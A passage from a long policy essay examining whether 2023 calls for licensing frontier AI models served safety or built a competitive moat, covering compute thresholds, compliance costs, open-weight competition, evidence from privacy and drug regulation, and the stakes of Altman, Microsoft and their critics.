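His alternative depends on the claim that wide access makes people safer because most would use AI to protect themselves and each other. Open-source software supports this claim, since many people can look for flaws and the developers can then send every user a fix. Biology may be different, because someone could release a germ in a day, while doctors would need months to make and distribute a vaccine, even with AI's help.

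Howard also wrote, "We have time," citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. That forecast now looks badly wrong. By April 2025, Ball, who opposed a central regulator, expected leading systems to soon match or exceed people at a wide range of intellectual work. Faster progress leaves less time to learn before regulating, but it also makes Howard's warning about power more urgent.

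Supporters of licensing can reply that cost and secrecy had already concentrated the industry by 2023. Without licensing, the same few companies would hold the same power and nobody would have the right to inspect them. Howard answered that a licensing board would potentially be the most powerful group in the world. His objection is strongest against a license that would keep out developers who could otherwise catch up.

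### Running the agency

A licensing board would also need the expertise to understand what it was licensing. Senator Blumenthal, a former attorney general of Connecticut, thought the companies would outmaneuver even ten new agencies if the agencies lacked money and scientists. In the transcript Hendrix published, he added that one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation. He said this was true of the FDA and the IAEA, the agencies that Marcus and Altman had cited as models.

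Licensing might not work even if it were well funded. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, asked whether companies could comply with each proposed AI rule and whether compliance would reduce the harm. They thought licensing did poorly on both counts.

Licensing would require a regulator to set standards before anyone knows how people will use a model. A general-purpose model has no single use to test. Developers also keep changing their models after release, and the regulator would have to decide which changes need a new license. Ball wrote that developers adjust their models almost weekly. The FDA's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, and at that rate of adjustment a model could change more than 40 times during a review of the same length.

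The FDA's work on medical devices is more encouraging. By August 2024 it had approved 950 devices that use AI, and it had begun to explore approving some future updates in advance. But a program that looks for tumors does one job, and the agency can measure how well it performs. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell thought drug-style approval would fit frontier models badly if governments applied it "simplistically", because the product is hard to define and nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms are.

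Guha and colleagues may have been too pessimistic about staffing. They described a daunting shortage of AI talent in government, but Ball reported that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable experts. An agency that reviewed only a few frontier models a year would need fewer experts than one that reviewed hundreds. Guha and colleagues expected the number of models needing review to grow as developers learned to do more with less computing power, and it would if the threshold for review stayed fixed.

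Guha and colleagues also questioned whether licensing was aimed at the right target. In 2023, MIT researchers reported that chatbots gave students with no scientific training advice on causing a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, and suggested inspecting the laboratories that can make viruses. This is a good argument against licensing the models of 2023, but a weaker one against licensing their successors, which is what OpenAI asked for, because those might give practical help that Wikipedia cannot.

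Guha and colleagues warned that licensing might keep developers out "purposefully, or unintentionally", and their other objections apply whatever the companies wanted. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), Stanford HAI's summary of their argument, recommended that the government collect reports of harmful incidents and oversee outside auditors, since it could do both without becoming drastically larger.

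### Lawsuits in place of an agency

Senator Hawley, who expected companies to capture any new agency, asked Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He wanted Congress to create a federal right of action that would let anyone harmed by generative AI (for example, by false medical or election information) sue the company, alone or in a class action. Altman said he thought people could already sue, but that clearer laws would be good.

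Marcus replied that the plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and would be too slow, since litigation can take a decade or more. When Hawley asked whether it would be slower than Congress, Marcus said that in some ways it would. He did not want to rule lawsuits out, but he thought existing law had gaps, such as having no good way to deal with a foreign government that uses AI to produce billions of false statements.

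Hawley answered that the threat of litigation is powerful, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion. He was right that a company may change its behavior long before a court reaches a verdict. But the threat works best when a particular person can show a specific loss, and no single reader could show that a billion lies had caused them much loss. It also works poorly against catastrophes that would cost more than the company owns.

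Ball had other doubts about the courts. He cited estimates that only about half the compensation in such cases reaches the victims, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they leave no precedent to guide other developers.

Lawsuits could also be especially hard on open-weight models. Ball observed that a developer can always take more precautions with a closed model, so a court that asks whether a company was careful enough could hold an open-weight developer responsible for almost any misuse. Hawley's plan would have left no agency for companies to capture, but it might still have protected OpenAI from competition by open-weight models.

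Hawley soon dropped his opposition to licensing. He and Blumenthal proposed an independent body to license companies that wanted to release sophisticated general-purpose models.

### Regulating uses instead of models

IBM wanted AI regulated at what Christina Montgomery called "the point at which technology meets society". The same model might suggest recipes for one company and screen job applicants for another. A rule about hiring can require the second company to test for bias without applying to the first.

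This approach has an advantage for competition too. If anyone may build a model, established companies cannot use a licensing office to stop them.

Howard also wanted to regulate uses. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it, but this holds only as long as nobody steals the model.

Ball supported some rules on how AI is used but thought they would not be enough. He imagined AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to pursue each fraud, while the company whose model made them possible might have no duty to prevent the next 10,000. He also warned that requiring companies to assess each use in advance would spread paperwork across the economy. Rules on use could burden every bank, hospital and employer that bought AI developers' products, while a license for frontier models would directly burden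 a few developers.

In a 2024 article for Brookings, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued that licensing alone would not be effective oversight, especially if it covered only the most capable models.

### Private regulators

Ball's own plan would provide expert oversight without letting any official keep a developer out of the market. A government commission would license private regulators, and AI developers could choose whether to join one. Each regulator would publish safety and security standards and audit its members once a year. In return, members could not be sued for damages when other people misused their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

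He expected capture to arise from ordinary contact, because officials who know less than the companies they regulate find it hard not to defer to them. His objection did not rest on suspicion of the companies, and he wrote that the technology industry had been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for moats in recent decades. He also worried that lawyers, doctors and teachers, whose work AI might replace, could capture a central agency and press it to hold AI back.

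Ball's remedy was competition among regulators. If one became slow or expensive, developers could move to another. They might also move to the most lenient one, so he proposed letting the commission revoke a careless regulator's license. Every developer that regulator had certified would then lose its protection, even if it had done nothing wrong, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax regulators. He also suggested limiting how many of a regulator's staff could come from the industry and requiring staff to sell their industry shares.

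The threat of revocation would matter most if all the leading developers joined the same private regulator, but the commission might then hesitate to revoke its license, because doing so would expose the whole frontier industry to lawsuits at once. Companies could also lobby the commission. Still, a captured private regulator would do less harm to competition than a captured licensing agency. The private regulator could deny a small developer protection from lawsuits, which might be expensive, but it could not forbid the developer to release a model. For the same reason, the plan could not stop a reckless developer that declined to join.

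Ball took much of the idea from an April 2023 paper by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, who also co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation". People close to the frontier developers were therefore already discussing an alternative to direct state licensing a month before Altman testified.

### What follows for the moat accusation

These objections would still apply if Altman could prove that he had asked for licensing purely out of fear. Training would still get cheaper, and a new agency would still need scientists. Similarly, a future model would be no less able to help someone build a weapon if it were proven that he wanted to shut out rivals.

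## Which companies a license would have burdened

If the moat accusation is right, the terms of a license should have burdened the leaders' rivals more than safety required. OpenAI had offered to exempt small developers and every model then on sale, so the burden on rivals would have depended largely on where the threshold was set and whether it stayed there. No government adopted OpenAI's version, but the United States and the European Union each set a threshold in the months after the hearing. The companies that exceeded those thresholds suggest which ones a license would have covered.

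### Who crossed the American and European lines

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and to share the results of their safety tests. The EU's AI Act, which negotiators settled that December, set its threshold at 10²⁵. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Both measures were weaker than a license because neither made developers wait for permission.

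For over a year, no publicly known model reached the American compute threshold. In August 2024, *Certified Safe* noted that no model trained so far had reached it. Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, found in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that only one model had exceeded it by February 2025. That model was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released that month. President Trump had revoked the order the month before. Musk founded xAI in 2023, so the first developer known to have passed the threshold was a newcomer, though a well-funded one.

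The European threshold was ten times lower and covered more companies. GPT-4 was the first model above it. By the end of 2023, Google and Inflection, a startup less than two years old, had reached it too. A list that Epoch AI kept until mid-2025 contains 33 models above the threshold from about a dozen developers, including the Paris startup Mistral, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models were also above it.

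The table gives training compute in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the European threshold is 1 and the American threshold is 10. All the figures are Epoch's estimates except the one for DeepSeek-V3.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Compute (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection | November 2023 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 |
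| Mistral Large | Mistral | February 2024 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 0.33 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 46 |

Some of these numbers are rough. When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch may estimate its compute from test scores. Its estimates for models with known compute were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so Mistral Large could easily be on the other side of the threshold.

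DeepSeek, a Chinese company that a hedge fund started in 2023, published enough to allow a direct estimate. Researchers usually approximate training compute as six times the number of parameters a model uses for each word fragment, times the number of fragments in the training data. For DeepSeek-V3 that is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or a third of the European line. Yet on a composite of standard tests that SemiAnalysis calculated, with the best result of the period set to 100, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5. Epoch estimates that GPT-4o took more than eleven times as much compute.

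A license with a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore have covered GPT-4o and exempted the free model that nearly matched it, putting OpenAI at a disadvantage instead of protecting it from competition. It would also have been a poor safety rule, because two models with similar abilities are presumably about equally dangerous.

A capability threshold would have treated the two models alike and been harder on OpenAI's cheaper rivals. Models that run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year, according to a 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If a government fixed the threshold at the abilities of today's best model, hobbyists would need a license within a year.

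The capability threshold Altman preferred could have protected OpenAI more, but such a threshold also tracks the danger more closely, so his preference is weak evidence of his motive. The moving threshold in OpenAI's June filing would have spared companies behind the leading developers some of the burden.

### How an exemption wears off

A fixed compute threshold spares followers at first and catches them later. Suppose that the leader trains its models with 10²⁶ FLOP, the government draws the line there, and a follower uses 10²⁵. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) puts the growth of frontier training compute at four to five times a year. If the follower's compute grows 4.5 times a year, it reaches the line after

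log 10 ÷ log 4.5 ≈ 1.53 years,

or about 18 months. At the rate of five times a year that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gave in November 2026, it takes 17. By then the leader is training with 10²⁷ FLOP if it has grown at the same pace. The follower is as far behind as ever, but it now needs a license.

If the government multiplied the threshold by 4.5 each year, the follower would never reach it. A rising threshold would also cover far fewer models than a fixed one. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (plausibly 10 to 80) and 235 by 2030. A threshold kept at a tenth of the largest training run would cover about 11 new models in 2030. For the European threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* expected between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

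The EU has already struggled to keep its threshold for "systemic" AI models up to date. The AI Act obliges the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn about AI, also supported revising it and letting developers rebut the presumption that their model is risky. Nine months later the Commission still had not committed itself, and tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

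So a leading company could have burdened its followers even by supporting a high threshold in 2023 and then opposing every attempt to raise it. Altman expected the threshold to fall as algorithms improved, which would have subjected the followers to licensing even sooner than in the example. Whether that would have been excessive depends on whether a model trained with 10²⁵ operations becomes dangerous as algorithms improve.

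### What compliance would have cost

Altman and Microsoft did not say what a license would cost, and figures from other fields vary widely. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that a company would spend between €193,000 and €330,000 setting up the quality-control system for a high-risk AI product. In fiscal year 2023, the FDA charged about $3.2 million just to review a drug application with clinical data. It waives the fee for a small company's first application, but the company still has to pay for the trials.

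If a license for a frontier model had cost $10 million, with about $3 million in fees and the rest for specialists and outside tests, it would have added about 10% to the cost of training GPT-4, which was around $100 million. *Certified Safe* projected that the largest training runs would cost $1 billion by 2027, and the same license would have added 1% to the cost of a run that size.

Whether a startup could have paid this amount depended on how much it had raised. Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, a few weeks after its founding, and could have paid for the license with less than a tenth of that. For a company with only the $500,000 that the startup program Y Combinator invests in each member, the license would have cost twenty times its budget. But such a company could not have trained a model close to the licensing threshold, so the license would have mattered to it only if the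 threshold were lowered or training became cheap.

Training does become cheap. At GPT-4's price, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $48 million in 2023. Chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since then, by Epoch AI's estimate, so three years later the same run costs

$48 million ÷ 1.49³ ≈ $14 million.

The next table sets the supposed $10 million license against the cost of training a model exactly at each line.

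| Threshold | Training cost, 2023 | License as a share | Training cost, 2026 | License as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $476 million | 2% | $144 million | 7% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $48 million | 21% | $14 million | 69% |

These estimates are crude because they assume that every developer pays the same price for compute and that the license never gets cheaper. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding research and failed experiments, which is $17 million per 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimates seem to be about the right order of magnitude. A license that hardly matters to anyone who needs it in 2023 can become a serious barrier by 2026 even if officials never change the rule.

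Penalties can also weigh more heavily on small companies. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it exceeds 3% for any company that takes in less than €500 million a year. A startup with €50 million in revenue could in theory lose 30% of it, while a much larger company could lose only 3%, though the Commission may impose less than the maximum.

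### Open-weight models

Open-weight developers would have more trouble with a license's conditions than with its cost, because they cannot monitor or withdraw a model once others have downloaded it. They could still report their training runs and let outsiders test a model before release, though the tests would also have to cover what the model can do after users remove its safeguards. But a duty to monitor users, recall a model or keep its weights secret would in effect ban open-weight releases above the licensing threshold.

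Microsoft's plan for licensed data centers came close to such a ban, while OpenAI's filings left the question open.

A monitoring condition has a real safety purpose when a model can write working attacks on widely used software, unlike the Texas truck limits that favored the railroads. In October 2026 Ament, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, some security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Such fixes show an attacker where the flaws are. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 per attack, and each needed only one click from the victim. If a customer did this with a closed model, the developer might notice and cut them off, but nobody can cut off a criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on rented machines.

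In 2023, a rule that kept LLaMA's descendants off the market would have removed competitors but prevented little serious harm, since nobody had shown that these models could cause it. OpenAI's proposed threshold would have exempted them.

A regulator could also take a gentler approach by testing whether a model is still safe after someone has retrained it to be harmful, and allowing the release if it is. Open-weight developers could pass that test with any model that lacks the dangerous ability. If a company insisted on monitoring when this test was available, its accusers would have a better argument than they had in 2023.

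### Evidence from privacy law, drugs and China

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018 and applied to large and small companies alike. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside companies more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, the sites' use of these vendors fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Small vendors lost the most. Concentration among vendors, measured by the sum of the squares of their shares, rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest.

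Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. The study also counted websites, so it does not show how much money changed hands.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, found a larger effect on newcomers. It examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps left after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. App makers are much smaller than anyone who trains a frontier model, and the GDPR had no high threshold below which companies were exempt, so the result is more relevant to a license that covered thousands of developers than to one that covered five.

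These studies are also relevant to motive, because they show that a rule can favor companies that never wanted it. Google and Facebook lobbied to weaken the GDPR while the EU was drafting it, then gained ground on their competitors when it came into force.

Drug approval is a closer comparison because it requires permission. Companies with a long record of applications tend to get their drugs through the FDA faster than newcomers do. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter used a mathematical model to show that this need not be favoritism. An honest regulator that fears approving a bad product can decide sooner about a company it knows well. A licensing agency for AI would have known OpenAI, Google and Anthropic best, so it could have decided on their applications sooner than on those of newcomers.

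But being first is not always an advantage. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern found that the first high-risk medical device of a new type spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in review than the devices that followed it. She estimated that a delay of that length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market, and found that small companies were less likely to go first. The novelty of the technology made little difference, but reviews became much shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that type of device.

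An AI agency in 2023 would have had no such guidelines. Stern's evidence suggests that the leaders would have faced the longest reviews while the agency worked out what to ask, and that later applicants would have benefited from the answers. Carpenter's evidence suggests that the leaders' familiarity would have helped them. Which effect was stronger might have depended on whether the agency published its standards or settled them with each company in private.

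China offers the closest thing to a test of licensing in AI itself. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and file with the government before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (Zhang, 2024) explains that the rules also require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In practice, these requirements work much like a license to release. The Chinese internet regulator had nevertheless registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and DeepSeek and other young companies had become serious competitors under its supervision, which shows that a permission requirement can leave room for many entrants. But the Chinese rules mostly concern what a chatbot says, and they do not stop a company from publishing its weights. An American license with strict security conditions could have left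 much less room for entrants.

Zhang thought licensing would be "unnecessary and even toxic" to competition among chatbots. He was writing about harms such as bias and misinformation, which he expected rival sources of information to correct. If he is right, a license that covered persuasion, as Altman once suggested offhand, would have hurt competition considerably while adding little safety. His argument does not extend to weapons or cyberattacks that a chatbot helps create, because a rival chatbot cannot undo the damage.

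### Competition without a license

The United States never adopted a licensing law, so the years since 2023 show how much competition the leading developers faced there without one. In that time, xAI started up and trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest known training run in a list that Epoch AI published in 2026. DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, all started in 2023. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026. Inflection reached the European threshold within two years of its founding, but Microsoft hired most of its staff four months later.

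Nearly all the entrants had rich backers, and several of the strongest were in China. An American license could have kept the Chinese companies' models off American clouds, but it could not have stopped those companies from training them. It would have most burdened companies in the United States that wanted to publish the weights of powerful models, including Meta.

Open-weight models have stayed close behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the time since a closed model on public sale first reached the open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier gaps were also short. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71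 days behind when it came out in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.

How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends a good deal on the test. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average in an index kept by Epoch AI. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch published in October, Barry put the gap on hacking skills at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 sets of tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may be preparing their models for questions they have seen. Raschka adds that closed companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

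Even by the longer estimates, open-weight models are a serious commercial threat to the leading closed developers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model came within three points of the closed leader on one index at 60% of the price, though Mozilla campaigns for open source. A customer who can wait a few months can often pay less and keep a copy of the model. The leaders would therefore have gained a great deal from a rule that removed such competitors, as the theory of raising rivals' costs requires, but a rule that applied only to the leaders would have hurt them badly.

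Even so, customers have kept paying for closed models, as Anthropic's revenue shows. A lead of a few months has so far been worth a lot of money.

None of this can show what the developers wanted in May 2023. Altman did not know then that DeepSeek would match GPT-4o, or that customers would keep paying for closed models. The gap between the leading closed models and free ones would have worried an executive who feared AI as well as one who feared competitors, because it determines how soon customers can switch to a free model and how soon a criminal can download an ability that the leading companies have only just learned to control.

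## What the advocates had said before, and what each side stood to gain

In early 2015, Altman asked governments to regulate advanced AI through a new agency. This was nine months before he and his co-founders announced OpenAI and more than seven years before it released ChatGPT. His warnings therefore came much earlier than one would expect if developers had talked up the danger of AI to protect their products.

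### Altman's warnings before OpenAI

Altman was then president of Y Combinator, the startup program. His blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* contains the sentence about the threat to humanity that Senator Blumenthal read back to him in 2023. He thought a superhuman machine might wipe people out without hating them, while pursuing some other goal, because most goals could make use of resources that people need.

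His proposals came in a second post. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) covered it on March 6, and to judge by the headline, calls for AI regulation were not new even then. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman wanted governments to:

- look for groups anywhere that seemed to be training such a machine, and have companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do;
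- require safeguards beyond a certain checkpoint, such as computers with no network connection, human approval for each round of self-improvement, and outside review of some of the code;
- require the first superhuman machine to watch for others under development but otherwise leave the world alone;
- pay for research by groups that complied, especially research on safety.

He thought this would take a new agency, because the US government had lost the technology industry's trust. He did not mention licenses, but the checkpoint resembles the threshold he described to the Senate in 2023, and the code reviews resemble the audits. The main thing he added in 2023 was an official who could refuse or revoke permission.

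Altman wrote that he generally considered technology over-regulated, and he made his living from startups, so he had no obvious business reason to ask for regulation. But he also gave up nothing by asking, because he believed superhuman machines were probably decades away and rules for them would not bind anyone until then.

His accusers can point to one sentence in the post, which said that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". His stated reason was that a great deal would depend on who built the first such machine. But a law written on that principle would deliberately favor some developers over others, and he soon started his own laboratory, which he presumably counted among the good guys.

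Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei. Amodei was then a researcher at Baidu, where Andrew Ng was chief scientist. He co-founded Anthropic in 2021. So at least two of the three executives LeCun accused in 2023 were discussing the danger years before their companies had anything to sell.

### The emails with Musk

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, later sued it, and the case made public many of the founders' private messages. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, begins with an email that Altman sent Musk on May 25, 2015, less than three months after the blog posts. Altman had concluded that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which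 a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would receive startup-like pay. "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation," he added. Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the same message from the court file.

Altman expressed both his fear of AI and his wish to beat Google in the same short email. This counts against the view that he invented the fear later to protect a product, and also against the view that rivalry played no part. In 2015, though, the rivalry was over who would control the technology, not over customers.

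A month later Altman mentioned a "regulation letter" that he and Musk had evidently discussed. He wanted to hold it back until the laboratory was under way, then publish it with a note saying that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He expected more people to support it once it was out. Musk agreed to everything in the email. Altman planned to time the call for regulation around the launch of his own organization, though someone who only wanted the letter to succeed might have done the same.

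Even in private, where people are often franker than before a Senate committee, Altman had reason to promise support for regulation whether or not he meant it. He was writing to a rich man whose help he wanted and who had already warned the public about AI. An email from November 20, 2015 is harder to discount because it describes a binding rule. Altman planned to require, in the new nonprofit's bylaws, the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and to refer to the rule in researchers' contracts. He proposed this before there was anything to release, though the permission would have come from a board on which he sat.

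### How OpenAI became less open

The early record helps OpenAI less on openness, where licensing and the company's business overlap most. In 2015 Altman argued that many AIs were more likely to stop the occasional bad actor than a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI be open* quotes this argument to dispute it. Jeremy Howard used much the same reasoning as Altman to argue against licensing in 2023.

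In January 2016 Demis Hassabis sent Musk a link to that essay and warned that giving AI away was "actually very dangerous", according to techyes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*, a copy of The Verge's list of exhibits. Hassabis worked for Google, which had little to gain from a rival that published everything, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, partly agreed with him. Sutskever told Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

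In March 2023, Sutskever told The Verge that competition was a stronger reason than safety for keeping GPT-4's details secret. This was consistent with his earlier view, since in both years he treated safety as a reason for secrecy that would matter more later. OpenAI did what was useful each time, publishing when it needed staff and keeping secrets when it had competitors. His remark is strong evidence against the claim that OpenAI kept GPT-4 secret mainly for safety, but weaker evidence about its reasons for wanting licenses.

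OpenAI adopted a charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit with no product. The charter does not mention licensing. In it, the founders promised to spread the benefits of AI broadly and said they expected safety and security concerns to reduce what they published. They also promised that if a careful project came close to artificial general intelligence before they did, they would stop competing with it and start assisting it. That promise is evidence against the accusation that OpenAI wanted a moat, although OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival was careful enough.

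OpenAI first acted on these concerns in February 2019, when it published only the smallest version of its text generator GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. It said that people might misuse the full version to produce fake news or spam. It released larger versions in stages, and the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI was already thinking about making money, since it created its profit-making arm in March 2019. But if it had been holding GPT-2 back in order to sell it, it would not have given the full version away nine months later.

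OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, its next model. It began selling access in June 2020, saying that sales would pay for research and that it could cut off customers who misused the model. That September it gave Microsoft an exclusive license to GPT-3. The next month, Altman texted Musk that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft seemed the best way to get them. From then on, OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to keep its models closed, so its secrecy is no longer evidence of which mattered more.

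### What Altman, Microsoft and Anthropic stood to gain

At the 2023 hearing, Senator Kennedy asked Altman, who was under oath, whether he made a lot of money. Altman answered that he was paid enough for health insurance and said, "I have no equity in OpenAI," according to Tech Policy Press. He had told Musk the same in a private text in October 2022. In August 2018 he had written that he liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted", though he might want shares if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that fell short of AGI.

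Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman confirmed in court in May 2026 that he holds an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that Altman had misled the Senate. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reports that Altman's lawyers then accused Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations." Altman's answer to Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI was accurate if "equity" means shares in his own name, but a senator who asked about money would have wanted to know about the indirect interest too.

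Altman's investments elsewhere are much larger than anything disclosed about the indirect stake. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) described a court document listing his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. They included $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-aging drugs. Altman testified that in late 2022, about half a year before the 2023 hearing, he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion. He said he took no part in the agreement the two companies signed in 2024.

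The document gives the value of the holdings at the end of 2025, not when he testified to the Senate. Still, the holdings gave him a reason to want OpenAI to grow. Licensing might have helped with that by removing OpenAI's rivals, but it would have hurt if it had delayed the company's next model.

Money may not have been what mattered most to Altman. In 2017, during a dispute over who would control OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever asked him in writing whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it related to his political goals. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Altman explained in court that he had been thinking of running for governor of California. If two of his co-founders could not tell what drove him, outsiders working from a Senate transcript should not be very confident that they can.

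Molo also listed four of Altman's former colleagues, including Sutskever, who he said had testified that Altman lied to or misled people. Altman disagreed with them, and the jury rejected Musk's suit that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Their testimony is a reason to give less weight to Altman's own account of his motives, but it does not show that his warnings about AI were false or insincere. The 2015 record supports those warnings without relying on anything he has said since.

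Microsoft's interest is easier to quantify. JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises* describes a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a $92 billion return, about seven times the $13 billion invested in OpenAI. Smith presented Microsoft's licensing plan four months later. Microsoft also rents out data centers, which would have needed licenses under the plan too.

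Microsoft's cloud business gave it a reason to help OpenAI from early on. In September 2016 it offered the nonprofit $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Azure, its cloud service. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous, and Altman replied that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the promotion. But a cloud company can also earn money from its rivals' models. In July 2023, two months after calling for licensing, Microsoft began offering Meta's open-weight Llama 2 on Azure.

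Anthropic's commercial interests have grown with its sales. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that when Amodei proposed a slowdown that September, his company was winning the race, preparing to go public, and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf granted, at least for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern was genuine. He asked who should set the pace, since a sincere executive can still be the wrong person to do it.

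### What the critics stood to gain

LeCun was working for Meta when he made his accusation. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it loses few sales by giving models away, and a good free model limits what OpenAI and Google can charge. A license that required developers to keep their weights secret would have stopped Meta from giving away its most capable models.

Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board, and his venture capital firm backed many AI startups. In December 2023, six months after his essay, the firm led a large investment in Mistral, which publishes the weights of some of its models. But the firm had also reportedly bought shares in OpenAI that April, and the rule Andreessen was attacking might have made those shares more valuable.

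Bill Gurley's firm, Benchmark, had just invested in LangChain, whose free software helps programmers build products on top of other companies' models. Benchmark was also an early investor in Cerebras, a chip company that had released its own open-weight models. Altman also had a stake in Cerebras, worth $3.2 million by the end of 2025. Ng's AI Fund starts companies that use AI, and free models make those companies cheaper to run.

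Such investors generally prefer light regulation. At San Francisco's Tech Week in October 2026, venture capitalists and AI founders were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026).

Most of the parties had money on both sides of the question.

| | How a license might have paid | How it might have cost |
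|---|---|---|
| Altman | Higher value for his indirect stake and for companies that sell to OpenAI | Delays to OpenAI's next model |
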